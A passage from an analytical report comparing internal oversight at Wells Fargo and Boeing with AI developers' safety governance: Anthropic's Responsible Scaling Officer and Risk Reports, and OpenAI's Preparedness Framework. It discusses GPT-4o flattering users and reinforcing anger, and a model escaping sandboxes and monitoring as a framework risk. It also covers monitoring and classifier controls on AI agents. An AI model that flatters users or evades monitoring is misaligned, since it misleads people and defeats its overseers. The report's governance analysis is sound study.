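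The auditors did not lack resources either. Julian testified that the 2016 audit strategy included 100,000 hours of work on sales practices. According to the OCC, the auditors spent none of those hours testing how branches opened accounts, which was where the misconduct happened. In September 2016, after the scandal broke, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say they had tested for this in the retail bank, but "I don't think we did."

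Part of the explanation is that the auditors often replaced control tests with "business monitoring", which meant following the risks in a business area without testing whether its controls worked. Julian argued that this made sense while the bank was changing its controls. The OCC answered that auditors who waited for controls to settle might never test a process that kept changing. AI developers will be tempted by Julian's argument because they constantly change their safeguards.

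McLinko had also grown close to the people he was auditing. He told his team that he wanted the retail bank's leaders to see them as "more of a partner" than an auditor. He promised those leaders no surprises in the reports to the board's committees. Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's risk officer, edited a draft audit report, and some of her changes appeared in the final version.

The failure extended to pay, one of the bank's means of enforcement. Julian was a non-voting member of a committee that recommended lower bonuses for executives who managed risk badly. By early 2016 he knew of five formal criticisms from the OCC, a critical report by outside consultants and his own department's poor rating. The OCC found no evidence that he raised any of them with the committee. The committee recommended cutting Russ Anderson's bonus by 4%, or $9,100.

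Julian's main defence on escalation was that the directors already knew about the problem, so repeating it would only have buried more useful information. This has some merit, since boards do receive too much paper. But the OCC pointed out that the misconduct had gone on for nearly four years, which showed that whatever the directors had heard was not enough. If an auditor may stay silent whenever someone else knows about a problem, nobody has to report it. McLinko's expert witness made a similar argument about planning, assigning some of McLinko's duties up to Julian and others down to McLinko's own managers, which left McLinko responsible for very little.

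### The case against the auditors personally

The OCC charged Julian and McLinko in January 2020. It alleged that they had recklessly failed to plan the right audits and to warn the board. It also alleged that Julian had kept negative findings out of the pay process and that McLinko had lost his independence. It didn't accuse either man of opening accounts or ordering anyone else to.

The OCC first sought $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko, then raised the amounts to $7 million and $1.5 million. After a 38-day hearing before the agency's own judge, the acting head of the OCC imposed the higher penalties in January 2025. Both men appealed to a federal court. In April, the OCC (2025) settled for $100,000 from Julian and $50,000 from McLinko, with a personal cease-and-desist order against each. Julian's payment was 1.4% of the $7 million penalty and less than 1% of the about $12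 million that the bank had paid him between 2012 and 2016.

The OCC had ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and banned her from banking, but in October 2025 it settled without requiring her to pay anything and lifted the ban. Its *Consent Order* (2025) set aside the earlier decision against her and stated that the settlement was not a ruling on the merits. Hers was the last of the Wells Fargo cases, so no federal court has ruled on whether a chief auditor is personally liable for failing to audit a known risk.

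The OCC maintains that its cases were "warranted and fully supported", and it collected more than $43 million from former executives. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian accuses the agency of raising his penalty because he refused to settle, and of using him to distract from its own poor supervision.

He has some evidence for the second charge. In 2017 the OCC admitted that it had found significant problems with the bank's sales practices and failed to act on them in time. In May 2015, one of its examiners had written that management was the problem and that focusing on audit gave management a "free ride". This is a serious objection to holding auditors personally liable, because the people who set the sales goals had far more power over the branches than Julian did. But Julian was responsible for his reports to the board, and an auditor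 can fail at his job even when someone else caused the harm.

The case was a weak deterrent. It took more than five years, and the bank's insurance paid the three defendants' legal bills, which together may have exceeded $100 million. A future chief auditor might conclude that misleading a board carries little financial risk, or that the job isn't worth taking.

### Boeing's engineers and their two employers

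Unlike internal auditors, who can only report, some Boeing employees can refuse to approve an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every detail of an airliner, so it lets engineers employed by the manufacturer make some of the checks on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed its own, and the FAA has overseen the company. The engineers act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions.

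Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. A congressional investigation completed in September 2020 found that the danger had come up during development, in a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

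The investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had measured the problem accurately but did not fix it. The FAA was also at fault, because its managers had overruled their own specialists on safety questions after Boeing objected.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each engineer Boeing selects. Supervisors who interfere with these engineers can face a civil penalty. Congress also ordered an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers that certify their own aircraft.

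The expert panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. It found that Boeing's senior managers saw the company's safety culture differently from the rest of its staff. Boeing had reorganised the certifying engineers so that managers had fewer chances to interfere with them, and the experts thought this had helped. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who loses work in a downturn. Some of the engineers also doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them.

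The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Boeing delivered the plan in May 2024. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. The FAA alleged that in one case a Boeing employee pressed a certifying engineer to approve a 737 MAX that the engineer had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had prohibited such pressure about three years before the alleged incident.

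Later that month, the FAA again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA had withdrawn this authority for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Alternating seems a sensible way to return authority to a company that has misused it, because the FAA can compare Boeing's results with those of its own inspectors.

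### What AI developers have and lack

Few AI developers' safety policies give auditors the direct access to the board that Schuett wants, and the Wells Fargo case shows that such access does little good if the auditor uses it to send reassuring reports. The bank's directors would have learned more from a list of what the auditors had not tested and an explanation of every change to the audit plan. An AI developer could easily require both. It could also let the deputy who runs an audit speak to directors without the chief auditor present, although that would not have helped at Wells Fargo, because the deputy, McLinko, was part of the problem.

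Protecting staff from their managers is harder. Boeing's experience suggests that forbidding retaliation is not enough while those managers still set pay and decide whom to lay off. An AI developer could stop its research and product executives from setting safety staff's pay. The safety staff's shares in the company would be harder to deal with, since the developer can hardly ask them to work for much less than everyone else.

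AI developers are strongest on technical skill, although Schuett warned that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. If the accounting research is any guide, a developer that had to choose between independence and expertise should be wary of an independent audit team that can't understand the evaluations. But Boeing's certifying engineers came under pressure even though they understood aircraft very well.

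AI developers differ most from banks and aircraft makers in how much outside oversight they face. Boeing needs a regulator's certificate for each airliner, but developers in the United States and Europe can release a model without one, and their legal duties are recent. Outside evaluators such as METR read some internal findings, but they can't stop a release.

Regulators don't always act on warnings, and both the OCC and the FAA handled some badly. But they could impose penalties that a company could not ignore, and keep them in place until it improved. In 2018, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its existing size. It lifted the limit in 2025. In March 2026, after two outside reviews of the bank's improvements, it ended the rest of its enforcement action (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). An AI developer's internal auditors can recommend repairs,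 but if the company doesn't make them, the auditors have no comparable outside authority to turn to.

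## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and noncompliance reports

Anthropic puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its safety policy. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. The officer can refuse to approve a release, which an internal auditor can't do. But the officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that someone has broken it, so enforcement depends heavily on who oversees the officer.

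### The officer's six duties

Under the policy, the officer must:

1. propose updates to the policy when it needs them
2. approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
3. review major contracts, such as deals with deployment partners, for consistency with the policy
4. oversee how the company carries out the policy, and make sure the work has enough resources
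5. receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
6. decide what the policy means when its wording is unclear

The second duty means that models need the officer's approval before release. In the three lines model, approving an AI system is first-line work, and overseeing other teams is closer to second-line work. The officer also handles staff concerns, which Schuett would send to internal audit.

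The sixth duty is broader than it looks. Earlier versions of the policy set out specific controls for each level of danger, which an auditor could have checked off. Anthropic came to see such lists as too rigid and now relies more on written arguments about risk, so somebody has to decide whether an argument is good enough. The company must also publish a separate risk analysis when a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, and careful people could easily disagree about which models qualify.

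### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes what the company's models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report covers every publicly available model and some that only staff can use, including any model doing fully autonomous, large-scale research.

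Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it. They must include the colleagues' criticisms, a valuable rule given that Wells Fargo's auditors never passed their private criticism on to the directors.

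The trust is an oversight body that can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders effectively choose the other three. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the reviewers.

The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. A company could use that argument to justify almost anything, so requiring their approval makes sense. But the chief executive and the officer judge first whether the argument plays a major role, and they can avoid the extra approval by concluding that it doesn't. The directors and trustees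 would have to notice this when they read the finished report.

Risk Reports also come too late to govern every decision. If Anthropic starts using a new model internally between two reports, it must explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If the model's risks significantly exceed those that Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company reached that conclusion on 1 May, it would have until 31 May to publish, three months after the model came into use.

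Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised that version to all staff with regular security clearance, who now get one with minimal redactions. The company explained that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. NPR puts the workforce at 5,300, so 200 is less than 4% of it. That could still be enough people to catch errors if they include the engineers who ran the tests, who are well placed to notice when the report describes a test wrongly. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the recipients.

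These readers can also object that the public version leaves out too much. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism of the company as long as they keep its secrets. But they can't delay a release, and they receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

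Anthropic also commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but does not say how often they happen or who does them. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the officer signed an approval, that 200 people received the Risk Report and that the board got its quarterly updates, but would not judge whether the officer was right to sign. Anthropic promises to ask the reviewers of its Risk Reports for a public statement, but makes no such promise about the procedural review.

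### Following one noncompliance report

Suppose an engineer discovers that the cyberattack evaluation for a new model was run on an earlier version, but the Risk Report presents the results as if they came from the version the company is about to release. The engineer isn't sure whether this breaks the policy or is just sloppy writing.

An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach can start with an informal question. Anthropic added this option when it revised its internal policy on noncompliance and retaliation in February 2026, and it published the revised policy in March. Asking informally helps because many suspected breaches will be misunderstandings, and few people want to formally accuse a colleague to find out. For example, an employee who suspects that testers failed to repeat an evaluation may learn that they did repeat it.

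An employee who isn't satisfied with the answer can file a formal report, named or anonymous, but it must concern the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, analysed an earlier version of the noncompliance policy and found that it did not cover other misconduct or violations of law in general. Anthropic said it had separate policies for those, which it had not published. The channel seemed to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as employees. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service.

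Anonymity may not protect her much. If only four people knew which version the team tested, the officer could probably guess who wrote the report.

Next she chooses a recipient. The officer is the default, but staff must also be able to go to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If her complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The recipient then has to decide whether testing the wrong version was a breach of the policy, a mistake in the report or, if the two versions are almost identical, a reasonable shortcut. This is a question of interpretation, which is one of the officer's six duties. The safety policy requires Anthropic to investigate promptly, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to delay the release during the investigation. The lack of a required delay may be the most important gap for this engineer,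 because a finding in her favour is much less useful once the model is public.

The investigators would compare the evaluation records with the version awaiting release and ask the testers what happened. If they confirm the complaint, Anthropic must take corrective action in proportion to the problem. Here that would probably mean repeating the evaluation and correcting the Risk Report. The officer could also withhold approval until the new results arrived. Anthropic must keep a record of the complaint and the findings.

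The board hears about the case in a quarterly update, which must cover both confirmed and rejected complaints, so the officer can't keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. But if the engineer files her report just after an update, the directors may not hear of it for three months. Anthropic must tell them promptly only if investigators have confirmed the complaint and it involves a material safety risk. In that case, the company may also choose to inform the public.

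Anthropic promises to protect people who report noncompliance from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance found four lapses. Two were the late evaluations and the weak testing techniques described earlier. In the third, staff had replaced the tests of a model's autonomy with ones they considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal change first. In the fourth, the evaluations in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety buffer the policy required. The buffer meant roughly that the tests should detect warning signs well before further scaling could make a model dangerous. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict such a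 margin with confidence.

Anthropic changed the policy in response to three of the four lapses. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, clarified the rule on autonomy tests, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. For the weak techniques, it began to track the gaps systematically. Each change is defensible, since rushed tests and a margin that can't be calculated help nobody.

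Since February 2026, the policy has made this kind of disclosure routine. Each Risk Report must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report and any missed goals for improving safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also summarises changes to the policy and describes how models are reviewed before internal deployment. It includes an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's analysis of misalignment risk. This assessment may catch errors, but it is not really independent, because Claude is reviewing an analysis of its own risks.

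Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with the latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes. So if a team weakens a safeguard and the company discloses this in the next report, the company may still have complied with the policy. The policy also calls for a strong attempt to avoid a significant increase in risk. An employee who objected to the weaker safeguard would have to argue that Anthropic's attempt was not strong enough, which is much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

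Outsiders have started to check the reasoning in these reports. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

### Recording everything

Self-reporting only works for lapses that somebody notices. In the longer term, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them, which its policy describes as an "eyes on everything" state. The AI would look for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and training that conflicts with the published constitution that sets out how Claude should behave.

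Auditors need an independent record to find changes missing from a register, and complete logs would provide one. If the logs covered evaluations, the engineer in the example could also use them to show which version the testers had used, instead of relying on the testers' memory.

The number of AI agents at Anthropic makes this more urgent. The company had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). That is more than five agents per employee, far too many for people to supervise by reading logs.

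Part of the monitoring already exists. The August *Risk Report* describes automated checks on internal use of models, including during training and evaluations, and tests of how well those checks work. Anthropic also isolates some models from other systems, reviews changes to its code, and uses classifiers to block certain actions. Most of these measures monitor what models do, while the plan would also cover the decisions and behaviour of the people developing them.

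Anthropic tracks this kind of work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched two experimental security projects and finished an internal report on how keeping data for different periods could improve its safeguards. The retention period matters here because investigators can't search deleted records.

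Anthropic has since met a more difficult goal. It wanted an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself, though a specific, dated goal does give outsiders something to check.

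Central records could also put the people who file noncompliance reports at risk. A system that looks for suspicious behaviour by insiders might flag an engineer who opens old evaluation files she doesn't normally use. If the officer or her managers could search the same logs, they might find out who had sent an anonymous complaint. Anthropic could reduce this risk by restricting searches about people and recording who makes them. The board, rather than the officer, would then need to see the record of those searches.

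### An officer with two roles

The obvious criticism of this system is that the officer both approves decisions and, by default, receives complaints about them. A complaint that a model should not have been approved is often a complaint that the officer made a mistake, and few people investigate their own mistakes well.

A good reason to combine the roles is that the officer knows the policy better than almost anyone, has the relevant evidence, and can withhold approval for a model as soon as a complaint looks serious. A separate investigator would have to learn the details and then persuade someone else to act. Anthropic has also created ways to bypass the officer through the alternative executive, the rule about board members and the quarterly updates.

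These safeguards work well when someone accuses the officer directly, but less well in the more common case where the complaint names somebody else. The engineer's report was about the testers, so it didn't formally concern the officer's conduct, and no board member had to receive it. But if the officer had already approved the release based on those test results, confirming the engineer's complaint would show that the approval rested on bad evidence, so the officer would have a reason to decide that the two versions were similar enough.

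The alternative executive is only a partial solution. That person doesn't report to the officer but probably reports to the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports with the officer. Both approvers also have a financial interest in the company if they hold shares. NPR reports that each of the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had a stake worth more than $20 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026.

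Anthropic could fix much of this by changing one rule, so that any complaint about a decision the officer approved counts as a complaint about the officer and also goes to a director. The rule should also exclude the officer from handling the case, since the current text guarantees only that a board member is among the recipients. An internal audit function would be more thorough, and it could check whether earlier complaints had led to real changes. The annual outside review is a weaker substitute because it covers procedure. It could find that Anthropic had investigated and documented every complaint, even if the officer had wrongly rejected all of them.

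### Rewriting the rule

A more serious problem is that Anthropic can remove a constraint by changing the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

The July 2026 version was the ninth, and the revisions don't all go in the same direction, as these five show.

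| Version | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A longer interval between full evaluations, but more duties for the officer | Looser timetable, stronger governance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The main security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional pledge to hold back without adequate safeguards, but new Risk Reports and Roadmaps | Looser limits, more disclosure |
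| 3.2, April 2026 | New powers for the trust over outside reviews | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports for fewer staff, but a duty to disclose every redaction | Mixed |

The February 2026 revision, Version 3.0, caused the most controversy. It ended the public commitment described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, regardless of what competitors did.

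Under the current text, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that have passed the threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It must then match those measures before continuing. If even one competitor is reckless, Anthropic may not be bound by either commitment.

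In its defence, Anthropic argues that one company can't make the world safe by pausing on its own. It says that if the careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It adds that it can still pause at any time. It also thinks third parties should eventually decide, probably through regulation, which safety arguments are good enough.

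The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. Since Anthropic can change the new text whenever it likes, he thinks the policy now rests on trust, and he treats it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports similar criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety or on principle, including delaying its model Mythos.

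Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes large sacrifices. But it doesn't rebut the point about commitments, because a company can behave well for years without being bound to. The argument about competitors is stronger, and it may well be correct about what a single pause would achieve. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original pledge in 2023. A promise to stop is most useful when the company has the most to lose by stopping, which is also when it will have the best arguments for dropping the promise.

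As some defenders point out, openly changing a policy is not the same as violating it. Staff therefore can't use the noncompliance process to challenge a change, because they can report only breaches of the policy in force. An engineer who thought version 3.0 was reckless would have had nothing to report once the board had approved it, and an outside reviewer would have checked the company against the new text.

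The trust's strongest power is that it must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but Anthropic could delete that requirement from its policy with only the board's approval and a consultation with the trust. The trust could respond by using its power to appoint a majority of the directors, but that would take time. NPR reports that the seven co-founders can also dissolve the trust if they act unanimously and with a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model.

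The policy faced a practical test in late 2026. Its threshold for automating AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means that two years of normal progress happen in one. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, progress at double speed multiplies it by about 81 (9 × 9), rather than 18.

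Anthropic revised this threshold in July so that it would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown that had other causes. For example, progress might stay at a factor of 9 a year when it would have fallen to 3 without AI. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic still told investors in November that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The narrower reading could have let the company put off this inconvenient conclusion, but it did not do so.

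It is less clear what the conclusion requires. The day before that filing, Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But outside review is compulsory only for reports that cover a model that has passed the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without yet having a model that triggers the review. The officer can decide whether that reading is right, although the trust can request a review in any case.

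The commitments to delay may not apply either. Other developers are also using their models to automate research, so Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence that no competitor is close. Under the 2025 policy, delay would have depended on whether Anthropic's own safeguards were good enough. In early November, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, promised to publish within weeks the company's own account of its compliance with the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

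## How OpenAI approves a release, with Google DeepMind for comparison

At Anthropic, a model needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval before release. At OpenAI, safety specialists advise on a release but cannot veto it. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, and the board can overrule it. OpenAI set these rules in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. It announced a rewrite in August 2026 but still used the 2025 definitions when it released its model GPT-6 Astra that September.

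### From test results to a decision

The framework covers three kinds of ability, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI looks for risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The review covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold, unless an earlier report has dealt with the risk. That can include an agent that only staff use, or an old model that customers can now retrain on their own data.

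Staff start with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has decided in advance which score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. It considers how reliable the tests are as well as the scores.

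If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. For example, a novice might trick a model rated High in biology into explaining how to make a pathogen, so the team might train the model to refuse, add a monitor that blocks harmful answers, and restrict who gets access. The report would describe how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

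The chief executive or his designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI explicitly denies the group any power to "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this, since an advisory committee could otherwise block a launch by never finishing its review. But it also lets the chief executive release a model before the group has reached a view.

He or his designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who often objects may not get a second term. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2025 that the rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives, and that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, was the chair. The framework does not name the members. A former employee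 told Obsolete that, even from inside, it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or whether it had kept those promises.

Staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may leave out highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take proportionate action. But the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board about these reports, whereas Anthropic's directors get a quarterly update.

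OpenAI's leadership also has more control over the rules. As with a release, the group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument, but OpenAI requires no additional approval.

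### What the board committee can do

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review release decisions and demand reports from the executives. Under the framework, the board may then reverse a decision or order a different course.

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included chief executive Sam Altman and several of his staff, so they were partly overseeing themselves. Altman left that September, when OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it was making the committee an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

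The committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. Under those agreements, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

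These promises are harder to withdraw than a company policy because OpenAI made them to two officials who can go to court. Kolter also has some distance from the business, since he sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

There is no public record of the committee using its power to halt a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may let executives speak more frankly, and a private warning may be enough to make them change a plan. But outsiders can't distinguish a committee that has quietly delayed several models from one that has approved everything. The committee would not pass the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, which is to describe a stop that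 someone has used or admit that there hasn't been one.

It isn't clear how regularly OpenAI consults either body. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The 2025 framework more firmly makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. But the newer description also covers early research stages that the older rule might not, so OpenAI may not have weakened the requirement.

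### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users too readily and flattered them, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI said it could also reinforce people's anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI described its mistake in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers who had tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch review had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released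 the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model that had learned to please users would also tend to do well in an A/B test that measured whether users were pleased. Of the reviewers described here, only the expert testers made judgements that didn't depend on that preference.

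OpenAI then changed its launch review. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block it. It promised to block a launch based on testers' impressions even when the A/B test results looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and new tests for sycophancy.

The testers raised the problem, but OpenAI has not named the person who overruled them. The account of this disagreement comes from OpenAI, though the public could see the flattery for itself. Nothing suggests that the Safety Advisory Group had to resolve the disagreement, because sycophancy is not a Tracked Category. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it judged that the risks didn't meet the definition of severe harm. A model can therefore satisfy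 the framework and still be unfit to release, and only the ordinary launch review would catch the problem.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and one line in a table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required, and had therefore broken California's new AI safety law.

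The dispute was about a table in the framework with one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. In the risk column, it says that a model with this level of hacking ability could escape the company's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction.

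OpenAI told *Fortune* that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require the safeguards only when a model had both abilities. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support, because it explains why the risk column mentions autonomy at all and because a model that can't act for long on its own is less likely to escape. But other parts of the framework favour the Midas Project's reading. In a separate table, OpenAI requires a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in *any* Tracked Category. In an appendix, it lists a lack of autonomy as one of five arguments a team can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment.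 Since a team would make that argument in the report, a lack of autonomy can hardly be a reason not to write one.

The same model might well have passed under either reading, but the team has to prove more under the Midas Project's. It must write down its evidence about autonomy, admit the limits of its tests, and persuade the reviewers that the remaining risk is small. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement no longer applies once the experts conclude that the model lacks autonomy. Since nobody could measure autonomy reliably, the stricter reading would have been more useful here.

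The group that confirmed the model's lack of autonomy also reviews launches, and the executives who want those launches appoint its members. Before the launch, an internal auditor could have pointed out the conflict between the two columns, the board committee could have decided what the rule meant, and OpenAI could have corrected the table. Instead, the public learned of OpenAI's interpretation when the company was defending a model it had already released.

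OpenAI has also interpreted other definitions in ways that reduced its obligations. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Obsolete points out that OpenAI had earlier released Deep Research, a web search tool, weeks before publishing its safety report, even though that report called the product a frontier model. GPT-4.1 may have posed little extra risk, but a company that decides what counts as "frontier" also decides which of its products need a full review.

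OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer document has no equivalent of the disputed line about misalignment safeguards, so an outsider making the same complaint today would probably find it harder to argue that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy.

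### GPT-6 Astra

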